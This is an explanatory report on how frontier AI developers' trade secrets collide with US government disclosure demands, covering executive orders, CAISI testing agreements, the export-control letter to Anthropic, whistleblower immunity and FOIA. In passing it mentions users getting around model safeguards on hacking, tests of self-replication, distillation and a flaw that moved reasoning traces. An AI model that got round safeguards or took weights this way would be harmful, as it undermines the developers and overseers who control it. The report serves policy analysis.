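# Trade secrets and national security disclosure for frontier AI developers

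## What do AI developers keep secret, and why do governments want to know it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Some laws define the term by the computing power used in training. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train such models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These frontier developers keep much of what they know secret because a rival who learned it could build a similar product for less. Governments want some of the same information because the models may help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and may act in ways their developers did not intend.

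Most disputes are about who receives the information. Under confidential reporting, a developer gives it to a government body that must not publish it. Public disclosure makes it available to anyone, including rivals and foreign intelligence services. A company may have good reasons not to publish a fact but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an agency with secure storage.

### How developers build a frontier model

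A developer needs many thousands of specialised chips, owned or rented, running for weeks or months. This computing power is usually called compute. The developer also gathers training data, including trillions of words of text from the internet and other sources. The model begins as a very large set of random numbers. The chips run pieces of text through it, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training use human-written examples, ratings of the model's answers and tasks with checkable results. The finished numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. Customers of most leading developers never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back.

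Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) sorted AI developers' secrets into the models themselves and three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so stealing them is difficult but possible, and the thief would get the model's abilities without needing a research team or paying for training. Algorithmic secrets are insights about how to design and train models, and can be as short as a sentence. Researchers often carry them between companies when they change jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI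 Secrets*.

Some of these secrets have already leaked. Toner gives three examples. In 2023, an intruder took algorithmic information from OpenAI's internal messages. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips. In spring 2026, Mercor, a supplier of training data, had a breach. None of the three incidents involved the weights of a frontier model.

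### The legal test, and why developers prefer secrecy

Under US federal law, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Theft, bribery and espionage are improper means. Reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) and independent discovery are lawful, so a trade secret gives no protection against a competitor who reaches the same idea alone.

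The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, also allows a novel compilation of public information to be a trade secret, even if every part of it is well known. This could cover an AI developer's carefully filtered set of web pages. The instruction excludes an employee's personal skills from trade secrets.

Measures that satisfy the test often also keep out spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. Courts also give weight to passwords and terms of use, according to *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a legal scholar's answers to practitioners.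 Information that a user can extract with a simple prompt has a weaker claim to trade secret protection.

Patents and copyright protect these assets poorly. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they arrived at it independently, but the owner must explain the invention in a document that the patent office may publish within 18 months. Rivals could then use the method inside their own data centres, where the patent holder would struggle to detect it. Weights are bare numbers, which patent law does not treat as an invention, and they come out of an automated process, while US copyright requires a human author. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide, therefore rates them as unlikely to qualify for either a patent or copyright, and notes that by mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights. Many developers patent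 selected technical improvements and keep weights, data and know-how confidential.

Relying on trade secrets instead of patents makes disclosure unusually harmful to AI developers. Publication ends trade secret protection, whereas a patent requires publication and protects the invention afterward. If a developer has to publish a training method, its rivals can lawfully use it the next day.

### What each kind of information is worth, and to whom

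Nine kinds of information come up repeatedly in arguments over disclosure. Their value to a competitor, a government and a hostile state differs a good deal.

| Information | What a rival would gain | What a government would learn | Harm if a hostile state obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole product, ready to run or modify | Little from the file itself, though it could run its own tests | The model's full abilities, with safeguards it could strip out |
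| Training methods | Months of research, sometimes from one sentence | Why abilities rose, and how easily others could repeat the gain | Faster progress for its own developers |
| Training data | A shortcut to the same skills | Whether the data include hazardous material | Better training data, and hints on how to tamper with the supply |
| Compute | An estimate of costs and of the next model's scale | Whether a legal threshold applies, and who else could afford such a run | A yardstick for its own programme |
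| Capability test results | A view of strengths and gaps | Whether the model could aid cyberattacks or weapons work | Knowledge of which misuses are worth trying |
| Security weaknesses | A possible way to copy the model | Whether the developer can keep spies out | A guide to breaking in |
| Incidents | Material for a sales pitch | What goes wrong in practice, and whether other companies face the same threat | Knowledge of which operations the defenders noticed |
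| Customer lists | Sales leads | Which hospitals, utilities and agencies depend on the model | A list of targets to reach through the model |
| Release plans | Time to prepare a competing product | Time to repair vulnerable systems | A date to act before |

Model weights are the clearest example of a secret that is very valuable to steal but seldom necessary in a report. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights, notes that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". An official who opened a file of weights would see only numbers. An agency can learn what the model can do by testing it through the developer's servers, without obtaining a copy of the weights.

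Governments most need to know about test results and incidents, and a competitor could do comparatively little with that information. Toner bases her main argument on this. She lists five things worth disclosing: test results, the goals that developers train models to pursue, the reasons for claiming that risks are under control, data on companies' internal use of AI to speed up AI research, and whistleblower reports. She observes "how little these categories overlap" with the trade secrets in her inventory. She told members at an earlier hearing on AI trade secrets, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), that security and transparency "do not need to be in tension".

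Toner's argument works better for topics than for documents. A good account of a test has to explain how the testers ran it, and Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that procedures and techniques can qualify as trade secrets. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability may qualify. Data on internal use of AI are also close to the algorithmic secrets on Toner's list, because they could show a rival which parts of research are worth automating.

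The sharpest conflict concerns security weaknesses, because an accurate report helps attackers about as much as defenders. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue. Researchers at the security firm Xint used the flaw to move one model's reasoning traces, the working it produces before an answer, to another model. That could make it cheaper to train an imitation. A government agency has a reason to know about such a flaw, but the developer has a reason to share the details with very few people until it has fixed the problem.

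Customer lists may get less trade secret protection in future. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) quotes John F. Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer, who expects courts to regard more information as too easy to obtain to deserve protection, because AI can process large amounts of data.

### Three audiences and three reasons to withhold

Toner separates three audiences for a developer's information. A government can receive material that bears directly on national security, such as results on cyber operations or nuclear weapons. An outside evaluator can inspect sensitive material on the developer's premises under a non-disclosure agreement, so little or nothing leaves the building. Releasing information to the public has the widest benefit but also carries the greatest risk.

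Developers withhold information because competitors could profit from it, because attackers could use it, or because it would embarrass the company by showing carelessness or contradicting what it has told customers. Competition is a strong reason not to publish information, but a weaker reason not to report it confidentially to an agency, provided the agency keeps the information secret. Security can be a reason to withhold information from any recipient, including an agency, that stores it less safely than the developer does. Embarrassment alone does not justify secrecy, but an outsider cannot easily distinguish it from the other two reasons. Hattingh argues that the legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough for firms to claim it for information they would "rather withhold" on less valid grounds, and that often only a court case settles whether the claim is valid. State laws on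 redaction, the removal of passages before publication, address this problem to varying degrees, and the constitutional protection of property limits how far a legislature can force publication.

These reasons can get mixed up in a single document. Suppose a developer reports that an unreleased model broke into a simulated company network in seven out of ten attempts, up from two for the previous model. An appendix records that training took 50,000 chips and 90 days. In a footnote, the developer credits most of the improvement to a new training method and describes it in two sentences.

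An agency responsible for protecting power grids needs to know the model's success rate, which tools it had, how much help it got from people, what each attempt cost, and when customers will get access. It does not need the recipe for the improvement. It does have good reason to ask whether the gain came from a bigger training run or a cheap change of method, because competitors can copy a cheap change quickly. The developer could answer that the change added less than five percent to the cost of training, without revealing the recipe.

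Compute is harder to hide. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, then 50,000 chips running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Readers can still calculate that total after it is deleted from the report if the number of chips and the duration remain. The agency may need the exact figure to apply a legal threshold, but a published version could give a range.

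An evaluator on site could read the full report, repeat some of the attacks and confirm that the shorter versions are fair. The public version might give the success rate but omit the steps of the intrusion for security reasons and the training method for competitive reasons. If the developer also removed the finding that its monitoring missed three of the attacks, it might cite security. That might be true for the few weeks it took engineers to fix the fault, but after that the developer would more likely be withholding the finding to avoid embarrassment.

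### The case for knowing and the case for secrecy

The state's case for disclosure starts with developers' own warnings. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is general, and a government that has to prepare hospitals, banks and armed forces needs the particulars early. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, describes an Anthropic model able to hack into software that experts had counted among the most secure in the world, and doubts whether defenders can repair so many vulnerable systems in time. Advance notice is most valuable when repairs may come too late. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack, including classified intelligence about who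 might misuse a model and expertise on weapons, so a developer working alone may misread its own results. Toner points out that technologies of comparable strategic importance were developed under government sponsorship or in firms closely tied to government, whereas private companies now build frontier AI, and Congress and the executive branch can see little of that work.

Governments cannot learn enough from what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Companies often published evaluations of abilities and risks but said too little about their methods for anyone to reproduce the evaluations. The drop in the average somewhat overstates the change,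 because the researchers revised their criteria and added new companies. Still, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, and some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

The developer's case against disclosure is that nobody can take back a secret once it is out. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told the House Judiciary Committee that government databases of sensitive AI information would become "a target list for cyber espionage". He was referring to a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that would have required some companies to report how they protect their model weights. Darrell Issa, who chaired the hearing, doubted official assurances more generally and called a protective order "just a promise". The law gives some support to that caution. *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts, advises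 companies that protection for information they give an agency is not automatic and depends on the specific statute and the assurances they obtain.

Developers also have a commercial worry, because the agency that reads a report may act on it. After the US government moved against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive intervention has a "chilling effect" on research and could make other developers hesitate before releasing a model. A company that expects an honest report to stop a launch has a reason to test less or record less.

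Villasenor's objection is strong for the kind of record he describes. A file on how a company guards its weights would be valuable to a thief, and a state could inspect the defences on site without collecting such files in one place. The objection is much weaker against reporting whether a model passed a hacking test. Toner's reply also deserves weight. Spies can already attack the company systems that hold commercially sensitive information, so that existing risk should be compared with the extra risk of keeping a second copy in, say, a classified government system.

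AI developers and governments want much the same thing on foreign espionage. At a House hearing covered in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said of China's main intelligence service, "You're looking at frontier model companies". Chinese companies also use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, names six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Toner had judged in April that it was unlikely to be even the main factor in their progress. The agencies infer its importance largely from the scale and sophistication of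 the campaigns, which are good evidence of the companies' effort but weaker evidence of how much distillation contributed to their models.

Detecting the practice depends on records that developers normally treat as confidential, such as which accounts send unusual volumes of requests and through which resellers. The agencies want companies to compare these records across model providers and cloud platforms, because the campaigns spread their traffic to avoid notice. Toner reports that companies already share some information, but that their lawyers recommend limiting this for fear of antitrust liability.

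## How does the US government obtain information from AI developers?

Congress has passed no law that requires frontier developers to report regularly to the federal government. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report, while President Trump's June 2026 order invites them to do so voluntarily. Ten days after Trump signed his order, however, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both.

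| Channel | Must the developer take part? | What starts the process | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Yes | Plans to train a very large model, or possession of a very large computing cluster | Written reports on training, security and test results |
| Testing agreements (since August 2024) | No | An agreement with the Commerce Department | Use of models before and after release |
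| Executive Order 14409 (since June 2026) | No | A finding that a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Use of the model for up to 30 days |
| Export-control letter (June 2026) | Yes | A Commerce Department decision about named models | Nothing directly, but the company has to satisfy officials before they lift the controls |
| Employees | No | A worker's decision to report | Whatever the worker knows |

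### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks. The legal basis for the requirement was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president steer industry for national defence and collect information from companies for that purpose.

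Companies had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected physically and digitally. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Until the government issued testing guidance, this requirement covered any tests the company had run on help with biological weapons, attacks on software, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

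The duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The hypothetical 90-day training run described earlier would have exceeded the general threshold, at 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Owners of computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in a single data centre. Reaching that speed would take roughly 100,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in less than 12 days.

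A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so officials could learn about a model at the planning stage. But compute only roughly predicts what a model can do. An improvement in method that needs little extra compute could produce a more dangerous model that stays under the compute threshold.

These provisions did not let Commerce demand the weights themselves. They did not mention training methods either, but the phrase "any ongoing or planned activities related to training" was broad enough to cover them. How much a company had to reveal about its methods would have depended on what Commerce chose to ask.

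To collect information about foreign developers, the order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking. These rules would have relied on the president's emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act.

The Defense Production Act gave developers one firm protection. If a company requests confidential treatment for information it supplies, section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing that information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. However, the president alone decides when the exception applies, and the clause sets no standard for how securely an agency must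 store the files.

The Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act in early 2024 to demand reports from leading developers, and in September it proposed a permanent rule. The rule would have required companies to notify the department each quarter of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the reporting thresholds.

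The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorise parts of President Biden's AI order. It said that the Act defines national defence narrowly, and that earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises involving physical goods. This argument is stronger against regulating AI than against collecting information about it, because the Act has a separate section on gathering information, which the Commerce Department has long used to survey defence suppliers.

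Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Commerce had not yet issued its final rule. But he cancelled only the order, and according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a president can still demand information from companies about commercial capabilities that affect national security.

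### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The government gained a second way to get information while the compulsory reporting requirement was still in force. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

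In May 2026 CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the administration had already renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit its own priorities.

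Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. An ordinary released model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it mainly shows how well the refusals work. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could do if they stole the model and removed its safeguards. This test is more useful for national security, but it requires officials to handle a more dangerous model than the one on sale.

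Little is known about how the agreements protect developers' secrets. NIST's announcement gives no confidentiality terms. It does not explain whether evaluators hold a copy of the model weights or only send requests to the developer's servers, how long they keep test results, or whether officials may use the results for other purposes. According to the announcement, evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through a group of experts from several agencies, so information given to the Commerce Department can reach other agencies. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which would help keep out spies but would not determine what officials may do with the findings.

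The public does not learn much either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer. The centre published some assessments until recently but had stopped by November 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report describes a division with no permanent head and $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had lost one director within days of hiring him and the next after a few months.

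Developers' information is also moving closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that an informal version of this arrangement had begun. Critics fear that politics will bias the findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. A more practical concern for developers is that they agreed to show their models to a technical agency, and the people reading the results may now answer to officials who decide what happens to those models.

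The centre cannot itself stop a release. When the May agreements came out, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews might affect how and when a model reached the public.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a new process for access to models before their developers release them. The NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, defends government networks and breaks into foreign ones.

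The process begins with a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The agencies choose a threshold score, also classified, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has scored above that threshold, after consulting the White House and other agencies. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still developing the model. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

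If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which are organisations given early access. The period ends with that early release, so the public may wait considerably longer. The developer and the government choose the partners together. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything as good. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for similar help.

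Trump refused to sign an earlier draft of the executive order, which allowed 90 days, and told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. His adviser David Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

The order makes the government's access subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". It requires only that these be "appropriate". Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules would limit who learns about the model. Cybersecurity rules would protect the systems on which officials handle it, and insider-risk rules would cover the vetting and monitoring of those officials. Intellectual-property protection would preserve the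 developer's rights in what it shows them. Limits on use may matter most, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks has an obvious interest in a model that is very good at doing so, and a developer may want a promise that officials will only test the model.

The list is fairly complete, but it gives developers little they could enforce. The agencies decide what counts as "appropriate", and under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its officials. If an agency leaked a developer's training method, the developer could not sue on the basis of this list and would need a separate statute or a signed agreement. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, makes secrecy a statutory duty.

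Wilson Sonsini notes that the order also doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", set a deadline for the NSA's answer or provide a clear way to contest it. The order uses the word "access", which the firm reads as giving the government a copy of the model, but which could equally mean sending requests to the developer's own servers. The difference matters because a spy could steal the complete weights if a copy were stored in a government system.

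Officials may also want more than a model's test scores. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about model design, training data and red-team results. It adds that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers. Villasenor raised the same objection to the 2023 order.

The agencies finished the framework on time but have not published it. On 3 August the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that cheaper models with openly available weights would be exempt. The main text is seven pages long, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework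 Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an account of a lawsuit seeking the framework's release. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Models that a developer keeps to itself can also stay outside the process. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that the world's best models are always ones that only their makers' staff can use. The institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, estimates that in early 2026 these internal models were about two months ahead of any public model. The 30-day period counts back from a planned release, so a model that the company never plans to release may never enter it. The order lets developers ask about models under development, but it is unclear whether officials could then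 test them. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the institute believes that the government has no visibility into the company's work.

Biden's order required developers to report plans to train a model, so the duty began before any sale. Trump's order applies based on what a model can do, so a developer cannot escape it by finding a cheaper way to train. An agency would still want to know about some models that each order leaves out. Biden's could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, and Trump's can miss one that a company uses for months without selling.

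The order also set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July to collect software vulnerabilities found with AI and coordinate repairs. Companies take part voluntarily. Protect Democracy (2026), the nonprofit that is suing for the framework, argues in its complaint that the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share such information. That law is temporary, and it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. During such a lapse, a company's lawyers have good reason to tell it to stop sharing.

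### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the company had ninety minutes to comply.

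The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Export rules normally apply to published categories of goods, but with this kind of letter, officials privately tell one company that from then on it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an existing regulation that lets the department require licences for specific exports by notifying a company. According to the America First Policy Institute, officials were worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might use the models.

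The legal basis was new. Anthropic does not ship its models abroad; users send prompts and receive replies. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether this means the company has "exported" anything. If it has not, the department has much less power over models that stay on American servers than the letter implied.

Commerce reportedly acted after learning that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, would not confirm this to Congress and said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global.

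Kessler's answer suggests that CAISI's assessments can supply the grounds for a compulsory order, even though CAISI tests models by consent. He did not tell Congress that results from Anthropic's own voluntary tests were used against it, and the trouble may have come from outside reports about the released models. Even so, lawyers for any company with a testing agreement will now have to assume that results it shares voluntarily can be used against it elsewhere.

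The letter asked for no information, but to get the controls lifted, Anthropic had to persuade officials that the models were safe enough. On 26 June Commerce allowed selected trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the commerce secretary's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. A company in that position has a strong incentive to show officials whatever they ask to see, and little leverage to negotiate confidentiality first.

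### Is this licensing in practice?

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government before launching them on 26 June. It had planned to open them to everyone, but announced, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview", and gave the government the names of the participating partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. These quotations and dates appear in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, in which Adam Conner argues that the framework is "voluntary" only in name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank usually friendlier to the technology industry, reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch.

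Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal journal, adds that the president could not have created such a requirement in this order anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow one, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to enforce it.

Critics argue that export controls supply the penalty that Executive Order 14409 lacks, which is different from claiming that the order is itself a licensing law. The letter to Anthropic is strong evidence for their argument. It imposed an actual licence requirement, under a statute, on a company whose models were already on sale. Wilson Sonsini had pointed out that section 3(c) of the order does not mention export controls, and that a model the NSA designates for its cyber capabilities is a strong candidate for them.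 A company can therefore refuse to hand over its model and still suffer from the designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made the same point in a post on X that Breaking Defense quoted.

The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI's statement shows that it changed a launch because officials asked. Conner is certain that the company had Anthropic's treatment in mind, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. Both are reasonable inferences, since the request came two weeks after the letter. But OpenAI could also have agreed to the delay, which turned out to last 12 days, for its own reasons, such as wanting good relations with a large customer or doubting the model's safety.

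The system also falls short of licensing in several ways. A licensing authority decides before a release, but Anthropic heard from Commerce only after releasing its models. The controls covered two named models and not their successors. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June and that no controls applied to it. Cheaper open models are reportedly exempt. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September the administration chose a voluntary pact with six companies on audits and internal controls instead of new rules.

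On balance, the critics are right about the summer of 2026. Officials decided who could use the most capable models from two leading companies and when, and at least one company waited for approval before a full launch. Two cases in one month do not show that every later release has needed approval, and the framework's secrecy makes this hard to check. "Licensing" may also be too generous a term, because a licensing law would ordinarily give a company published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, and could set rules for how officials treat the applicant's secrets. In June 2026 the government exercised power over developers' releases without those safeguards.

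The pressure probably gets the government more information in the short run, because few companies will want to surprise the Commerce Department with a powerful model. It also strengthens companies' motive to record less and gives them a reason to use a model internally for longer before telling anyone outside. Nobody has published evidence of how developers have balanced these incentives.

### Employees as a channel

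Officials can also learn a company's secrets from the people who work there. Normally an employee who passes on a trade secret risks a lawsuit or prosecution. Congress made an exception in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). A person is immune under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal.

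Suppose an engineer finds that her company told investors its models had passed a safety test they had failed. She could give the test report to the Securities and Exchange Commission in confidence to report suspected securities fraud, but she would not have the same immunity if she posted it online. The immunity also covers contractors, including outside evaluators. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with their workers. An employer that leaves it out of a worker's agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that worker over a trade secret.

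The protection covers liability under trade secret law. It does not expressly bar a claim for breach of contract, and it does not stop the company from firing the engineer. Nor does it excuse breaking into files that she had no permission to open. It also may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee had taken documents to his lawyer, and the judge refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because the employee still had to show facts that qualified him for immunity.

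The largest gap in section 1833(b) for AI is that it protects only employees who report a suspected violation of law. Many of the things that worry people inside these companies are legal. A developer that trains a model with extraordinary hacking abilities, uses it internally and never tells the NSA does not violate Executive Order 14409, because participation is voluntary. An employee who told the NSA about that model would have no clear immunity. Under Biden's order, hiding a large training run from Commerce could have been a violation, and an employee who reported it in confidence would probably have had immunity. The move from compulsory to voluntary reporting therefore also narrowed employees' protection, although section 1833(b) itself did not change.

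Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill. The act would bar companies from punishing workers who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category would cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. A worker fired for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use employment agreements to make workers give up these rights.

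Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. If it becomes law, it would mainly address retaliation and would not change the wording of the trade secret immunity. A worker who reported a legal but dangerous project could then have a strong claim to get her job back but still face a dispute over whether she was allowed to reveal the secret.

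## What protects a company's secret once a US agency holds it?

A file that a developer gives to a federal agency usually becomes an agency record. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which Protect Democracy is suing for the unpublished review framework, lets anyone request such records without giving a reason. That includes the developer's rivals. The agency must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts (Varadarajan, 2024). Information that officials only view on the developer's own servers generally stays outside FOIA, because the agency never obtains a record of it.

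### Exemption 4: commercial secrets

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets. It also covers confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a "person", which includes a company.

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA's Exemption 4 than in the federal definition described earlier. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) limits the term to secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices that a business uses to make its products. In 2001 the court refused to treat an airbag's features and performance as trade secrets because they described the finished product, not how the maker produced it. By the same reasoning, a training method would be a trade secret, but a model's test scores would be protected under the exemption only if they qualified as confidential commercial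 information.

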